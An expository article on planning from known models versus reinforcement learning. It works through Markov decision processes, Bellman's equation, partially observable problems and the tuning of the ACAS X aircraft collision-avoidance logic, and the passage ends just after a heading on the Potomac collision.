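# Learning to act under uncertainty: reinforcement learning and planning from a known model in autonomous systems

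## The decision problem and the two ways of solving it

Decision making under uncertainty means choosing actions whose results nobody can predict with certainty. Engineers face this problem whenever they build an autonomous system, which is a machine or program that acts for long stretches without a person approving each step, such as a collision-avoidance unit in an airliner, a warehouse robot, or a software agent that runs commands on a computer. They use two main families of methods to solve it. In planning from a known model, the decision-theoretic approach, somebody specifies how likely each result is, and a computer uses this information to work out the best rule for acting. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries actions, records what follows, and improves its rule from the results. Many working systems combine the two.

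The choice between planning and learning affects safety. A planner depends on the model it is given, which may be wrong, and a learner sometimes gains experience by making harmful mistakes. Both methods start from the same formal problem and share most of their vocabulary.

### Agents, actions and rewards

An agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Kochenderfer's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2015), a textbook from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, counts people, robots and pure software as agents. Its first example is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners must carry. TCAS takes in the range, bearing and altitude of a nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. Pilots vary considerably in how they respond, so the advice does not determine what happens next.

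A delivery robot carrying parcels from a loading bay to an office faces a much smaller problem with the same structure. It can take a long route, which always takes 10 minutes, or a corridor, which takes 4 minutes if clear and 20 if blocked. The robot cannot see from the bay whether the corridor is clear.

The *state* is everything in the present situation that affects what happens next. Here, the robot is at the bay with a parcel. The *actions* are the two routes. The *reward* is the number the system is designed to maximize. When it is more natural to count something unwelcome, such as minutes, engineers minimize a *cost*, which is the negative of the reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state.

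A policy can do better than a fixed list of actions. Kochenderfer shows this with a problem of two successive decisions. Going down first leads to a sure reward of 20. Going up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, moving up next earns 30 and moving down earns nothing; in the other, the rewards are reversed. An agent that must choose both moves in advance would earn only 15 on average by going up, so it goes down and earns 20. An agent with a policy goes up, observes which state it has reached, and then chooses the move that earns 30.

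Some problems end after a set number of decisions, so the total reward is a plain sum. Others have no natural end, and the sum can be infinite. A strategy that yields 1 per step then has the same infinite total as one that yields 100 per step, although anyone would prefer the second. The usual solution is a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the two strategies total 10 and 1,000. The choice of γ also changes what the agent does. In one of Kochenderfer's examples, an agent moves about a grid of 100 cells, where one cell gives a reward of 3 and another several steps away gives 10, and no rewards follow after the agent collects either one. When the agent starts beside the 3, the best policy goes directly to it if γ = 0.5 but heads for the 10 if γ = 0.9.

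The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. A state may bring little immediate reward and still have a high value, because states with high rewards tend to follow it.

### The Markov decision process and Bellman's equation

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) by five items: the set of states, the set of actions, the transition probabilities, the reward function and the discount factor. The transition probabilities, T(s′ | s, a), give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Together they are the *model*. The reward function, R(s, a), gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

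The name comes from the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whether it holds depends on what the engineer includes in the state. If a pallet that blocked the corridor on the last trip tends to still be there on the next one, the state needs to include the result of the last trip as well as "at the bay with a parcel". *Decision Making I*, Katie DC's lecture slides on Kochenderfer's book, lists common ways the assumption fails in practice. For example, people moving near a robot may affect its sensors without being included in its state, or its map may contain errors.

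Write V(s) for the value of state s under the best possible policy. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

The left side of the equation, V(s), is the value of state s to an agent that acts as well as it can from there on. On the right side, R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The sum is the average value of the next state, with each possible state s′ weighted by its probability. The factor γ discounts that average because it lies one step in the future. "Max over a" means the largest total of immediate reward and discounted future value across the available actions. Once V is known, the best policy is to take the action that attains this maximum in each state.

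Because V appears on both sides of the equation, it can't be computed directly from the right-hand side. Value iteration, one standard method, solves the equation by repeated substitution. A short problem from Gammelli and colleagues illustrates the equation's two terms, the immediate cost and the expected later cost. A store can hold two units of an item and faces a demand of 0, 1 or 2 units per period, with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Each unit ordered costs 1, and the store also pays the square of the gap between stock and demand. Since the aim is to minimize costs, "max" becomes "min". Suppose the shelf is empty with two periods to go. Ordering nothing has an expected cost of 1.5 now and 1.3 in the last period, or 2.8 in total. Ordering one unit costs 1.3 now and 1.2 later, or 2.5 in total. Ordering two reduces the later cost to 0.58 but costs 3.1 now, or 3.68 in total, so the store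 should order one unit.

Richard Bellman, the mathematician behind the equation, became interested in problems of several successive decisions in the summer of 1949, while he was a consultant at the RAND Corporation, as Stuart Dreyfus recounts. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) stated the principle on which the equation rests. Whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that the first one produced. The classical approach was to list every possible sequence of decisions and compare them, which is unwieldy for even moderately long problems and virtually impossible when results are random. Bellman saw that the agent can avoid much of this work because it needs only a rule for choosing a decision in its current state.

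Bellman's examples were industrial and military as often as mathematical. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) considers a machine that may produce defective items or break down, with probabilities that depend on how many items it has produced since each of its parts was last inspected. The owner has to decide when to inspect, repair and replace the parts. In the 1954 paper, the owner of two gold mines has one delicate machine, which may be destroyed each time it is used, and must choose which mine to send it to next. In both problems, the owner knows the probabilities in advance.

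### The robot's choice when the odds are known

Let q be the chance that something blocks the corridor on any one trip, and suppose that each trip is independent of the last. The corridor then takes, on average,

4 × (1 − q) + 20 × q = 4 + 16q minutes.

The long route takes 10 minutes and the corridor averages 4 + 16q minutes, so the two are equal at q = 0.375. The corridor is better below that value and worse above it. At q = 0.2 the corridor averages 7.2 minutes, saving 2.8 per trip, while at q = 0.5 it averages 12, which is 2 more than the long route.

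In Bellman's equation, the reward for each route is minus its expected time. The future term doesn't affect the choice, because there is none for a single parcel, and for a long series it is the same for both routes, since the robot returns to the same bay either way. Someone who knows q can therefore solve the problem with a one-line calculation.

This does not make every trip go well. At q = 0.2, one trip in five takes 20 minutes, but the corridor was still the right choice on that trip because the criterion is the average. The average can be the wrong criterion. At q = 0.3 the corridor takes 8.8 minutes on average, yet a hospital whose samples spoil after 15 minutes should not use it. Gammelli and colleagues describe the expected-cost criterion as risk-neutral and mention worst-case performance as one alternative. An engineer can also keep the average and change the reward by adding a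 large penalty for any late delivery. Whether the system uses planning or learning, a person has to choose the criterion and the reward.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

"The robot does not know what will happen" can mean three things.

The robot may be uncertain about the *result of an action*. It knows that q is exactly 0.2 but still cannot tell whether this trip will be a bad one. More experience does not help, because the next trip would be just as random after a thousand more. An ordinary MDP covers this case completely.

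The agent may be uncertain about its *present state*. A robot may not know which of two identical doors it is standing at, or whether a shape its dim camera shows in the corridor is a trolley or a shadow. The facts are already settled, but the robot's sensors do not reveal them. TCAS constantly faces this uncertainty because its measurements of the other aircraft contain errors. A partially observable MDP models this kind of problem. The agent maintains a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and updates it as observations arrive.

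Or the robot may be uncertain about the *model itself*, because it has not been told what q is. This uncertainty does shrink with the right kind of experience, and the robot's own choices determine what experience it gets.

DC's slides match the three kinds of uncertainty to an MDP, a partially observable MDP and reinforcement learning respectively. This is a good first guide but a little too neat, because the kinds occur together. A robot with an unknown q and a dim camera has all three. An unknown model also does not strictly require RL, since an agent can hold a belief over possible models as it can over possible states. The behaviour of other people and machines is a further difficulty, which designers often treat as the first kind of uncertainty. For example, they model pilots' varying responses to a TCAS advisory as another random result.

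If the robot does not know q, it has nothing to compare with the threshold of 0.375. Taking the long route always takes 10 minutes and teaches it nothing about the corridor. If q is in fact 0.2, the robot will keep losing an average of 2.8 minutes per trip, and no observation will ever reveal the loss. If it tries the corridor and the trip takes 20 minutes, it learns only a little, because even a corridor with q = 0.2 is blocked one time in five. The opposite mistake is easier to discover. A robot that keeps using a corridor with q = 0.5 wastes an average of 2 minutes per trip, but it sees the frequent blockages. The robot therefore has to decide how many slow trips to risk in order to learn about q.

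### What divides the two approaches

Planning from a known model and reinforcement learning both aim to maximize expected reward, and both rely on Bellman's equation. They differ in how they get their knowledge of what actions lead to. A planner is given the transition probabilities T and the reward function R, so it can calculate the sum in the equation. A learner has only records of the reward and next state that followed a particular action in a particular state, and it has to estimate from them what the planner calculates. Q-learning, for example, keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state, without estimating transition probabilities. Other methods first estimate the model from experience and then plan with it. Gammelli and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as solving an optimal control problem within an incompletely known Markov decision process (MDP).

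A supplied model may come from data. If the building's staff look through 200 old delivery records, find 40 blockages and give the robot q = 0.2, the robot is planning from a known model. The staff estimated q, and the records did not come from the robot's own actions.

Kochenderfer lists planning and RL last among five ways to design an agent, which differ in how they divide the work between the designer and the computer. In explicit programming, the designer foresees every situation and writes down what to do. The published standard for TCAS, for example, has 1,799 pages, according to DC, and 440 of them are pseudocode. In supervised learning, the designer shows the agent examples of the right action. This works when an expert knows the right action, but the agent generally does no better than the expert in new situations. In optimisation, the designer specifies a range of candidate strategies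 and a measure of performance, and a program searches the range by running simulations. Planning is a form of optimisation in which the model also guides the search. RL does not assume that anyone has the model in advance, and the designer provides only the measure of performance.

The designer supplies that measure, the objective, in each of the last three cases. If a robot's objective counts only minutes and leaves out the people it brushes past, the robot will keep ignoring them whether it was given q or learned it.

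The two approaches are so close because they share an ancestry. Bellman's 1954 survey ends by mentioning the "very difficult mathematical problems" of learning processes but does not pursue them. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (1998) presents Bellman's dynamic programming as the first of the newer field's elementary methods, before two kinds of learning from experience. Different notation makes the connection hard for newcomers to see. Control engineers tend to minimise a "cost-to-go", while RL researchers tend to maximise a "value". Gammelli and colleagues cover both, and change symbols from one chapter to the next although the problem stays the same.

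RL can also be a reasonable choice when a model is available. DC's slides recommend it when the model is unknown "or very complex". A state made up of n yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ possible settings, so thirty facts give more than a billion states, and a planner that has to visit each of them may never finish. In such cases engineers often use the model as a simulator and train a learner in it.

### Simulators, frozen policies and continuing learners

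That practice shows why two further distinctions need to stay separate from the first.

One distinction is between learning in a simulator and learning in the world. A *simulator* is a program that produces sample results of actions, using a model that the learner may never read. To simulate the corridor, a programmer has to choose a chance of a blockage, q, and the learner's experience will reflect that number even if it is wrong. If the programmer chooses 0.1 and the real figure is 0.5, the learner will settle on the corridor after enough simulated trips, because it averages 5.6 minutes in the simulator. In the real building it averages 12. A planner with q = 0.1 would make the same mistake. Learning in a simulator spares the building and its occupants the learner's errors, but the policy still depends on somebody's model. Learning in the world removes that dependence but exposes the building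 and its occupants to those errors.

The other distinction is whether the system keeps learning once it is in use. A *frozen policy* is learned earlier and no longer changes, while a *continuing learner* keeps changing its policy after deployment. Only the rule is frozen, so a robot with a frozen policy can still turn round when it meets a pallet, if its policy prescribes that for the state. But it cannot learn from a month of meeting pallets in a corridor that the corridor has become a poor choice of route.

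The robot could come by its policy, and keep or change it, in any of these ways:

| Source of the policy | Fixed during use | Changing during use |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with a supplied q | Staff load q = 0.2 once, and the robot takes the corridor from then on | Staff re-estimate q every month, and the robot plans again with the new figure |
| Learning in a simulator | The robot practises on simulated trips, and its makers freeze the result before delivery | The robot starts from its simulated practice and goes on adjusting to real trips |
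| Learning in the building | The robot makes trial trips for a month and then stops learning | Every trip shifts the robot's estimates for as long as it works |

Only the lower two entries on the right are continuing learners. In the top right the policy also changes, but a person supplies each new figure and can check it first. All four lower entries use reinforcement learning, but they pose quite different risks. A maker who freezes a policy can test the same policy that will run in the building, whereas tests of a continuing learner apply to the policy it had on the day of the test. The drawback of freezing is that the policy stays the same when the building changes. If a new tenant starts storing crates in the corridor and q rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the robot with the frozen policy keeps using the corridor, at 12 minutes a trip, until somebody intervenes.

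## Planning from a known model

The delivery robot could choose its route with one line of arithmetic because no trip affected the next. In most planning problems, an action also changes which choices come next, so the planner needs a good action for every state that might arise. It can compute these actions before the system goes into use and store them, or do part of the computation each time the system has to act.

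### Working backwards from the last step

Value iteration starts at the end, where nothing is left to decide and the cost of a state is simply the cost of finishing there. For a state with one decision left, the planner takes each action in turn, averages the final costs that might follow, adds the immediate cost and keeps the cheapest action. The results then stand in for the final costs when the planner moves on to states with two decisions left, and so on back to the start. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, write the step as

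Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × min over a′ of Jₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

Here C(s, a) is the immediate cost, and Jₖ(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s with k steps to go and acting as well as possible afterwards. This is Bellman's equation with costs instead of rewards, no discounting, and a count of the remaining steps.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the method with a grid of boxes for two aircraft approaching each other. The paper is about the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned as a successor to TCAS. Each row of the grid represents an altitude difference between the aircraft, and each column represents the time left until they pass. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collision carries a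 penalty of 1 and each step with an instruction to the pilot carries a penalty of 0.01. Without an instruction, the aircraft stays in its row with probability 0.5 and drifts up or down one row with probability 0.25 each. If the system instructs the pilot to climb, the aircraft rises one row with probability 0.6, and two rows or none with probability 0.2 each. An instruction to descend has the same probabilities in the downward direction.

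One step before the aircraft pass, if both are in the same block, doing nothing costs 0.5 on average. A climb costs 0.01 for the instruction plus 0.2 for the chance that the aircraft does not move in time, or 0.21. If the aircraft is one block above the other, doing nothing costs 0.25 and a climb only 0.01. Two blocks apart, they can no longer collide. With these three numbers the planner can fill in the previous column. In the same block with two steps to go, a climb costs 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.058, while doing nothing costs 0.11. Further columns follow in the same way:

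| Steps to go | Same block | One block apart | Two blocks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Climb or descend (0.210) | Move away (0.010) | No instruction (0) |
| 2 | Climb or descend (0.058) | Move away (0.012) | No instruction (0.003) |
| 3 | Climb or descend (0.029) | Move away (0.014) | No instruction (0.004) |
| 4 | No instruction (0.022) | No instruction (0.015) | No instruction (0.006) |

With four steps to go, the best action for two aircraft at exactly the same altitude is to wait. An immediate climb would cost 0.025, while the aircraft may separate by chance, and there is still time to act if they do not. This choice follows from the probabilities and costs; nobody wrote a rule for it. The calculation for ACAS X produced the same kind of delay for aircraft at nearly equal altitude. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the delay surprised many people who had worked for years on TCAS,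 which has no such delay. Waiting avoids some unnecessary alerts and some early instructions in the wrong direction.

The backward calculation covers every possible trajectory without listing any of them. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that the ACAS X model has more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe, yet the computation takes about 10 minutes.

If a problem has no last step, the planner repeats the update until the values hardly change. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) gives a bound for deciding when to stop. If no value changed by more than ε in the latest round, no value is further than γε/(1 − γ) from the true one. At γ = 0.9, a largest change of 0.01 guarantees an error of at most 0.09.

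Having to visit every state in every round limits the method. Altitude and speed are continuous, so engineers first divide each into a set of grid values, and the number of states is the product of the number of values for each variable. In *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs*, Bai, Hsu and colleagues describe each of two aircraft by six numbers: three for position, one for heading, and two for horizontal and vertical speed. Ten grid values for each of the twelve variables would give a trillion states. They estimate that even a coarse grid may have hundreds of millions.

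Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer reduced the size of the tables needed for TCAS-like systems, whose advice affects only vertical motion. They treat horizontal motion as an uncontrolled process and separately calculate how long it will be until the aircraft are close horizontally. One table then covers about 472,000 vertical states and another about 730,000 horizontal states. A single table of all the combinations would have had about 345 billion entries. The method no longer works if the system can order a turn.

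### Planning again at every step

A system that can compute while it acts needs to plan only for its current state, not for every possible state. Model predictive control (MPC) does this by searching for the fixed sequence of actions with the highest expected total reward over a short horizon. It carries out only the first action, observes the result, and plans again from there. With three actions and a horizon of ten steps, there are 59,049 sequences to compare, regardless of how many states the world has.

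MPC saves computation by leaving out the agent's future reactions to what it observes. In Kochenderfer's problem of two successive decisions, MPC would take the sure 20 and miss the 30, because it compares fixed pairs of moves and doesn't account for the agent seeing the result of the first move before choosing the second. Lauri and colleagues report that MPC does at least as well as carrying out the whole original sequence without revising it, but that nobody has a bound on how far it may fall short of the best policy. MPC also ignores rewards beyond the horizon unless the engineer adds an estimate of them.

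Tree search accounts for how the agent will react to what it observes. The tree branches on every action and every observation that might follow, so a problem with three actions and two possible observations has six branches after one step and about 60 million after ten. Sampled tree search explores only a small part of this tree by repeating four operations many times. Starting from the present situation, the program follows the tree built so far, choosing an action at each node. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a node. It then simulates further steps from that node with a simple policy to get a rough estimate of the total reward. Finally, it uses this estimate to update the average for each action along the path.

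Most programs choose actions on the way down by an upper confidence bound. Each action gets the score

average result so far + c × √(ln N / n)

where N counts the visits to the node, n counts how often the program tried this action there, and c is a constant. Suppose that after 100 visits one action has an average of 0.5 from 80 tries and another has 0.4 from 20. With c = 1 their scores are 0.74 and 0.88, so the program tries the second one next, since its average is still uncertain. This combination of tree search and confidence bounds has the name UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". It explores, but only in simulated futures, where a bad choice costs computing time and nothing else.

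UCT needs only a simulator that can draw a next state, reward and observation, so it can handle problems whose transition probabilities nobody could write out. It converges on the best action given unlimited samples, but Lauri and colleagues warn that with a realistic number it can spend too long in a deep branch that looked promising early on. Another family of planners limits the tree by fixing a set of random scenarios in advance, which guards against this problem but searches promising branches less deeply.

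The number of states still affects online planners, though less directly. A richer description of the world usually gives each action more possible results, which widens the search tree, and makes each simulated step take longer. A search that cannot look far enough ahead in the time available returns a poor action. Bai and colleagues note that online methods have trouble meeting the time limits of collision avoidance, where the aircraft may be seconds apart.

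### Hidden states and beliefs

So far the planner has known its current state. When it does not, the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). A POMDP extends an MDP with a set of possible observations and a sensor model, O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence.

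The sensors can be poor. *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, by Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, models the equipment that TCAS uses, which measures range with a standard error of 50 feet but bearing with a standard error of 10 degrees. At five nautical miles, a 10-degree error makes the other aircraft appear nearly a nautical mile to one side of its true position.

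An agent that reacts only to its latest observation can do very badly. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with two states that look identical. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and earns 1, while the other action leaves it in place and loses 1. The action that earns 1 in one state loses 1 in the other. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that could see its state would earn a discounted total of 10. An agent without memory that always takes the same action earns 1 at most once and then loses 1 on every later step, for a total of −8 at best. Choosing by coin toss earns 0 on average. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, and earns 8 even if its first guess is wrong.

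Remembering everything would take ever more storage, but the agent does not have to. Its belief contains all that the past can tell it about what to do next. After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ over s of T(s′ | s, a) × b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability that the action has taken the agent to each state. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

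Spaan follows a robot through these updates in a circular corridor with three identical doors. Its sensor distinguishes doors from bare wall correctly 90% of the time, and each move carries it three, four or five cells. At first it could be anywhere. After it moves and sees a door, its belief has three peaks of equal height. After it moves again and sees another door, one peak is much higher than the others because the doors are unevenly spaced. The third observation is bare wall, which fits most of the corridor, and the belief spreads out again. The robot's certainty can fall from one step to the next because moving adds uncertainty and some observations remove very little.

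### The tiger problem

In the standard small example, an agent faces two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a treasure, with both arrangements equally likely. Opening the treasure's door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's gives −100. The agent may also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time.

Opening a door at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100, or −45. After one growl from the left, the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5, which is still worse than listening again. If a second growl agrees, Bayes' rule gives

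0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97

and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7. If the second growl comes from the other side, the two cancel out and the agent is back at 50%.

Although opening a door now pays, listening once more may pay better. Only the lead matters, meaning the number of growls from one side minus the number from the other. If the problem ends when a door opens, and later rewards count in full, the policies "open once the lead reaches this number" compare as follows:

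| Lead required | Belief when opening | Value of opening | Average cost of listening | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | +6.7 | 2.7 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 | 4.2 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | +9.9 | 5.7 | +4.2 |

Under the best policy, the agent listens until it has heard the tiger three more times behind one door than behind the other. Listening doesn't move the tiger or earn a reward, so it is valuable only because it improves the later choice of door. A planner that works with beliefs accounts for this value without a special rule for gathering information. The policy depends on the model's assumption that the agent hears correctly 85% of the time. If its hearing is really no better than chance, a lead of three means nothing, and the agent will confidently open a door and meet the tiger half the time.

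### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Bellman's equation still holds when beliefs replace states, but there are infinitely many beliefs, even with two doors. Planning is still possible because the value of any fixed plan is a linear function of the belief. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 110p − 100, opening the left-hand door is worth 10 − 110p, and listening is worth −1. With a single decision left, the best value at each p is the highest of these three lines, so the best action is to listen when p is between 0.1 and 0.9 and to open a door outside that range.

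The number of lines grows very quickly with the length of the plan, because a plan has to specify what to do after each observation. In the tiger problem, there are 3 lines for one decision, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Many of these lines are never the highest, so the planner can discard them, but finding them takes a lot of computation. According to Lauri and colleagues, exact methods suit problems with up to a few dozen states.

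Complexity theory indicates that no method will remove the difficulty in general. Spaan reports that solving an MDP is P-complete, so a computer can do it in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. That size includes the list of states, however, so a problem with many states can still take a long time. Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method for problems this hard.

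Approximate solvers cover only some beliefs. Point-based solvers sample beliefs that the agent could reach and keep one line for each, so there are never more lines than sampled beliefs. A robot that starts in a known place will never reach most of the mathematically possible beliefs. Bai and colleagues write that the fastest solvers of the time could handle nearly 100,000 states with this method. The solution may not be optimal, but some solvers also compute a limit on how far it falls short.

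QMDP, an approximation that needs less computation, first solves the problem as if the state were visible. It then averages each action's value over the current belief and picks the action with the highest average. This in effect assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, so QMDP never takes an action just to learn something.

Whether that matters depends on the sensors. The approximation is reasonable in Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's collision avoidance logic because the aircraft's equipment measures the other aircraft's position every second, whatever the logic advises. Bai and colleagues studied unmanned aircraft with a camera or radar that covers only part of the sky. They computed their policy with a solver that plans with full beliefs. When the sensor detects nothing, the policy turns the aircraft right for two steps to scan more of the airspace, then flies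 level if nothing has appeared. The policy was surprisingly small, with 59 nodes for the camera. Bai and colleagues suggest that the worst case does not arise here because the other aircraft is easy to avoid once the sensor has found it.

### From hand-written rules to a computed table

TCAS is rule-based. It extends the present paths of both aircraft in straight lines and estimates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both numbers are small, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after 5 seconds with an acceleration of a quarter of *g*. It selects the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest climb or descent rate that gives enough. Engineers added many rules to this basic procedure to compensate for sensor errors and for pilots who respond differently than assumed.

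On 1 July 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the pilot told to climb followed an air traffic controller instead, so both aircraft descended. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that changing the other crew's instruction from descend to climb would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow the reversal. Engineers later modified TCAS to handle this situation. The underlying weakness was that TCAS predicts a single future in which pilots comply, so every departure from it needs a rule written in advance.

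ACAS X replaces the rules with a calculation based on a probabilistic model of where the aircraft will be next and a set of penalties. The model includes varying delays in the pilots' responses. The penalty is large for a near mid-air collision (aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other) and small for an advisory, with further penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb. The resulting MDP may have as many as 10 million states. Value iteration solves it in about 10 minutes on a single processor thread of a 2012 desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes.

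Once a second during flight, the system takes new measurements, updates its probability distribution over the positions and speeds of both aircraft, and uses it to look up the best advisory in a table computed before the flight. To change the system's behaviour, engineers adjust the model or the cost function, compute a new table and load it, without modifying the onboard software. Researchers have also tried compressing such tables into neural networks, which raises questions about how to verify the networks.

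Unmanned aircraft range from less than a pound to many tons and carry very different sensors. Temizer and colleagues argue that writing and certifying separate rules for each combination of aircraft and sensors would be very difficult. With a planner, engineers instead supply a new model and run the computation again.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer describe in full an earlier version of the logic, which shows how the costs determine its advice. They set the cost of a near-collision at 1, a first alert at 0.01, strengthening an alert at 0.009 and reversing it at 0.01. An alert is therefore worth issuing, roughly, if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. In one simulated encounter, the expected costs after 19 seconds were 0.044 for a descent, 0.046 for no alert and 0.055 for a climb, so the logic advised a descent. Two seconds later it strengthened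 the advice, and the aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. TCAS also advised a descent in this encounter, but six seconds later, and a near-collision followed.

### When pilots differ from the model

The table is computed entirely from the model, so errors in the model can lead to errors in the table. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested the effect of such errors in half a million simulated encounters. One version of their logic assumed that pilots always respond on a fixed schedule. Another assumed that a pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory does so with probability 1/6 each second, which gives an average delay of five seconds. During an encounter, this second version also tracks the probability that the pilot is responding, based on changes in the aircraft's vertical speed.

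They then ran both versions, and TCAS, with simulated pilots of several kinds. The near-collisions per 100,000 encounters were:

| Logic | Pilots respond on a fixed schedule | Pilots may ignore all advice after a change | Pilots may keep following the old advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned for a fixed schedule | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Planned for varying responses | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 |

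The logic planned for predictable pilots had 142% more near-collisions with the first kind of unpredictable pilot. The logic planned for variation did almost as well as the other when pilots were predictable, and the difference between 5.8 and 5.9 is well within the sampling error of about 10%. Even the version with the wrong pilot model did better than TCAS. However, these simulations left out sensor noise and took aircraft movements from a statistical model of US radar data.

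In tests in 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS alerts and generated others from models of the airspace. ACAS X gave 40% fewer alerts overall than TCAS. It gave 56% fewer when aircraft were intentionally passing 500 feet apart vertically, and 78% fewer when the intended gap was 1,000 feet. Engineers measure safety by the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, a reduction of about 46%. Kochenderfer and colleagues report the reduction as 47% in one place and 54% in another.

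On approaches to parallel runways, however, ACAS X gave 38% more alerts than TCAS. Aircraft there fly close together on purpose, but the engineers had not included such approaches in the model, so the planner treated ordinary landings as possible conflicts. To correct this, the engineers created a separate table for these operations.

### Setting the costs

Setting the costs took at least as much work as setting the probabilities. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of revision over fifteen months. The first version was substantially safer than TCAS by risk ratio, but it was unfit for use in a cockpit. It reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. It also gave 54% more advisories to cross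 the other aircraft's altitude, which pilots are reluctant to follow because they have to steer towards the threat.

The logic was already the best available for the penalties it had been given, so the engineers changed the penalties. They raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for any further reversal in the same encounter, which in effect forbids one. They also penalized an advisory more the more it differed from what the aircraft was already doing, so that "level off" carried a lower penalty than "climb" for a crew about to level off anyway. After each change they computed a new table, reran all the simulations and examined individual encounters by hand, eventually hundreds of them. By comparison, a small set of changes to the rules of TCAS had taken nearly six years to develop and validate.

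The final version of ACAS X had a risk ratio of 1.48%, against 3.60% for TCAS in the same simulations. This means that for every 1,000 near-collisions that would happen with no system, about 15 would happen with ACAS X, including around 8 new ones caused by its advice. Compared with TCAS, crossing advisories fell by 53%, reversals by about two thirds, and disruptive climbs and descents by 28%. Holland and colleagues put the reduction in alerts at 50% in one passage and 59% in their summary. ACAS X did slightly worse on one measure, strengthening its advice 6% more often, because it tends to start with the mildest instruction likely to be enough.

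These results compare collision-avoidance logics using standard models of pilots and sensors, so they do not measure how real crews respond to the advice. The engineers also tuned ACAS X against many of the measures on which it then did well. The comparison is not circular, though, because the safety tests drew their traffic from a richer statistical model than the one inside the planner.

Experiments by Bai and colleagues on unmanned aircraft show that the outcome can depend strongly on a single penalty. They set the penalty for a near-collision at 10,000 and varied the penalty for each step spent manoeuvring. The risk ratio rose from 0.0007 at a manoeuvring penalty of 0.1 to 0.002 at 1, then jumped to 0.097 at 2 and 0.25 at 5. In every case the solver searched for the best policy under the stated penalties. An engineer who raised the manoeuvring penalty from 1 to 5 to save fuel would have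 made near-collisions about a hundred times as likely.

### Permitted actions and the Potomac collision

Bai and colleagues also measured the benefit of giving the aircraft more actions. When the aircraft sensed with the camera and could only climb or descend, the best earlier planner had a risk ratio of 0.035. A finer treatment of the same problem, without a grid, halved this to 0.017. When they modelled the aircraft in three dimensions and let the planner order turns as well, the ratio fell to 0.0007.

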